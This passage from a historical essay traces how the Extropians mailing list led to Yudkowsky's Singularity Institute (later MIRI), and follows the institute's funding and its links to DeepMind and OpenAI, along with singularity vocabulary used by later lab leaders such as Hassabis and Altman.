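Some members of the movement also received Lanier's criticism well. On the Extropians list, Dan Fabulich called his essay "a fantastically good piece of work". Sandberg was less impressed but agreed that there was a lot of "badly thought out fluff" about technology and the end of the world, some of it his own. Kurzweil replied at length, and in Edge's *One Half an Argument* he accepted Lanier's point about subjective experience. These few friendly replies can't show how open the whole movement was, but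 one would not expect them from a sect.

### From mailing list to institute

Much of this took place on the Extropians list, a discussion group with no programme of its own, but Yudkowsky wanted one. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his "Singularitarian Principles" to 1 January 2000, and the first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and related subjects, to 6 February. On 27 July, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins.

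The Singularity Institute's first aim was to build the AI. In an announcement of its tax-exempt status, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity. He also said it was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects. Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says that the institute was founded to accelerate AI and has focused on the risks since 2005. The change was more gradual than that suggests, since the announcement already listed Friendly AI among its subjects.

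By 2010 the institute's tone had changed. In 1998 Yudkowsky had written that no deliberate action could prevent the Singularity. He and his colleagues now wrote that if the outcome were predetermined, "there would be no point in trying to intervene". They said they did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and that they wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". They no longer treated a good outcome as certain, which had been half of the combination that worried Vinge.

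The institute reached a wider public through its Singularity Summits, held every year from 2006 to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki. In the same period, Yudkowsky's essays on the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong attracted the readers who became the rationalist community. According to the EA Forum, the institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and by June 2022 it had received almost $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism.

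### Links to the AI companies

The clearest link to a present AI company is financial. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 and needed an investor. According to an entry in the database LittleSis, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at Yudkowsky's annual conference, which Thiel helped to fund. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis prepared for a year and then talked to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight in chess. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. The two accounts are consistent if the party was for conference attendees.

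Other claims about DeepMind's funding are overstated. The forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* drew a correction, evidently from Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He had not taken part in the first round, and his fund joined two later ones and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build such systems. But the post is a founder's statement about why his company exists, which is better evidence of influence than a similarity between two texts.

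The early writers had a documented influence on what the companies' founders wanted to build and who paid for it, but this doesn't show that the companies also took their methods from these writers. In its 2010 paper, the institute expected AI to be "primarily a software problem that will require new insight". DeepMind and OpenAI made much of their progress by training neural networks, which Yudkowsky had distrusted, with more and more computing power.

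In other cases, the only evidence of influence is a resemblance. The equations economists now use to model AI research look much like those Solomonoff published in 1985, but economists already had their own theories of growth, and similar questions tend to lead to similar equations. Showing that he influenced them would require a citation, a letter or a recollection.

Laboratory leaders use the early writers' vocabulary. In 2026 Hassabis told a Stanford audience that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He expected AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster. If that revolution took a century, the change he described would take a decade, which is a soft takeoff by the early writers' standards.

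Altman went further in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that the takeoff had started and that AI's help with AI research was an early form of recursive self-improvement. He used Vinge's and Yudkowsky's terms but expected gradual change that people would adapt to along the way, a future closer to Max More's "Surge".
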